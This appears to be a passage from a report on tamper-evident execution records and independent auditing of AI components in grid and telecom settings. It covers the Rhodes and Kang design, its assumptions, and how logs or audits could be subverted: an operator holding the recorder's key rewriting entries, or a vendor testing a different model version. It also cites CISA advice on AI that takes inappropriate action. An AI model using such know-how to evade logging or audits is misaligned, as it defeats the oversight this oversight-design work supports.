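A log is poor evidence if its owner can edit it after an accident. In *Proof of Execution*, Rhodes and Kang (2026) propose a record that exposes such edits. They work for the software company AlphaBitCore and designed the system mainly for financial firms.

The design gives different parts of the system separate powers. A planner, such as a language model, proposes an action under a contract that states what it may do and for how long. A gateway allows or refuses the action and signs its decision. Only a component called the effector has the credentials to carry out actions, and it must wait until a recorder has sealed an entry about the action. Each entry contains a hash of the previous one, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text. If someone changed "shortcut" to "consistent" in entry 500, its hash would no longer match the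 one stored in entry 501.

A validator then checks five conditions:

- a valid contract authorised the run;
- the gateway approved every action, and each action stayed within its approved scope;
- refused actions had no recorded effect;
- the chain of entries is intact;
- the recorded software versions and inputs match the fingerprints in the entries.

If all five hold and the entries are well formed, the system can issue a signed certificate. Rhodes and Kang prove that the chance of an attacker obtaining a valid record for a run that broke the rules is at most

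negligible + *ε*₁ + *ε*₂ + *ε*₃

The negligible part is the chance of forging a signature or finding two texts with the same fingerprint. The other terms are the chances that an action goes unrecorded (*ε*₁), that the record omits an input that influenced the run (*ε*₂), and that the recorder's clock runs backwards (*ε*₃). These depend on how well the operator runs the system, and the paper doesn't estimate them. If they were 1%, 2% and 0.1%, the guarantee would allow a failure probability of 3.1%, however strong the cryptography.

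The proof also assumes that nobody has compromised the gateway's or the recorder's signing key. An operator that holds the recorder's key could rewrite entry 500 and every entry after it, then sign them all again. If a regulator is to rely on the log, someone other than the operator should hold that key, or at least receive regular fingerprints of the log. The claim that every action is recorded holds only if the effector alone has the credentials to act. A technician who can log in to a base station directly could make changes that the log doesn't record.

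In tests on a single computer, the system added about 2.7 milliseconds to each run, which would take more than a quarter of the shortest window for an xApp. In 10,000 trials of each type of attack, the validator rejected every altered record and every record of an action that had bypassed the gateway. Rhodes and Kang acknowledge that the design guaranteed this result and that it confirms only that the mechanism works.

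A typical record of eight events took up 1.1 KB after compression. At one record per second, six months of logs would need about 17 GB. The saved inputs could add ten to a hundred times as much, so the total for one component might exceed a terabyte.

A valid record doesn't mean the action was safe. Rhodes and Kang state that a contract that permits harmful actions produces valid records of them. False telemetry would also pass, because the record preserves whatever the component received. The certificate could prove to a regulator that the verifier returned "consistent" at 14:03, but not that the verdict was right.

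### Who runs the verifier, and who sees the activations

The vendor has the easiest access to the activations and the strongest interest in a clean result. The operator bears the consequences of a fault but often lacks the access and the specialists. A third party can be independent of both, but it needs the vendor's cooperation and the operator's data.

The operator could run the daily monitoring and own the log, while a third party does the certification and repeats part of it on recent traffic. The third party should report to the operator or the regulator, because a vendor that pays the auditor can choose a lenient one.

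Access is simplest if the component runs on the operator's computers, since the operator can then give the auditor the model. If the vendor hosts the model, the auditor could send its software and secret test cases to the vendor and receive only the results. That protects the vendor's weights, but the vendor could run the tests on a different version of the model. Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale uses the lowest of its three grades, so an independent auditor that depends on evidence the vendor can alter still gets a poor grade. Signed records of the model version and occasional on-site inspections would help.

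The law only partly helps regulators. Under the EU AI Act, authorities can demand a high-risk system's documentation and data sets, but they can demand its source code only if other checks have been exhausted or proved insufficient. The Act doesn't mention activations. In the United States, CISA advises operators to negotiate for what they need, including details of every AI feature, the ability to switch features off, and notice if the vendor finds signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. An operator that wants an internal audit should negotiate access to activations before signing the contract, because it has little bargaining power afterwards.

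The auditor's access creates risks too. Signalling logs can reveal where customers are, and grid models show an attacker which lines matter most. CISA ranks this kind of engineering data among the most important to protect, so the auditor may have to work on the operator's premises.

### Who answers for a missed fault

Suppose the verifier approves the command to open one of the town's two supply lines, and the other line overloads. The cause might be a wrong line rating in the operator's records, a mistake in a predicate that a reviewer approved, a defect in the verifier, or a component that the vendor updated without notice. A log of the source and version of every input can narrow down the cause, and without one each party can blame another.

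CISA holds that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety. It advises operators to define everyone's role in advance to avoid confusion over liability, but doesn't say how to divide it. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as a subject for future work. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that workshop participants also asked for clear responsibilities across vendors and access to useful evidence.

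The EU's AI Act makes the provider responsible for the system's design and documentation, and the operator responsible for monitoring it and using it as instructed. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, so a manufacturer can owe compensation to people injured by defective software even if it was not negligent. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, which might include the verifier's logs, and can presume a defect if it refuses.

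It is safest for an operator to assume that buying a verifier transfers none of the operator's duties. A contract can require the verifier's supplier to pay for a missed fault, but the grid regulator will still ask the operator why a town lost power. The verifier's log can also count against the operator. If it shows three weeks of uninvestigated alerts, the operator will find it harder to argue that the failure was unforeseeable.
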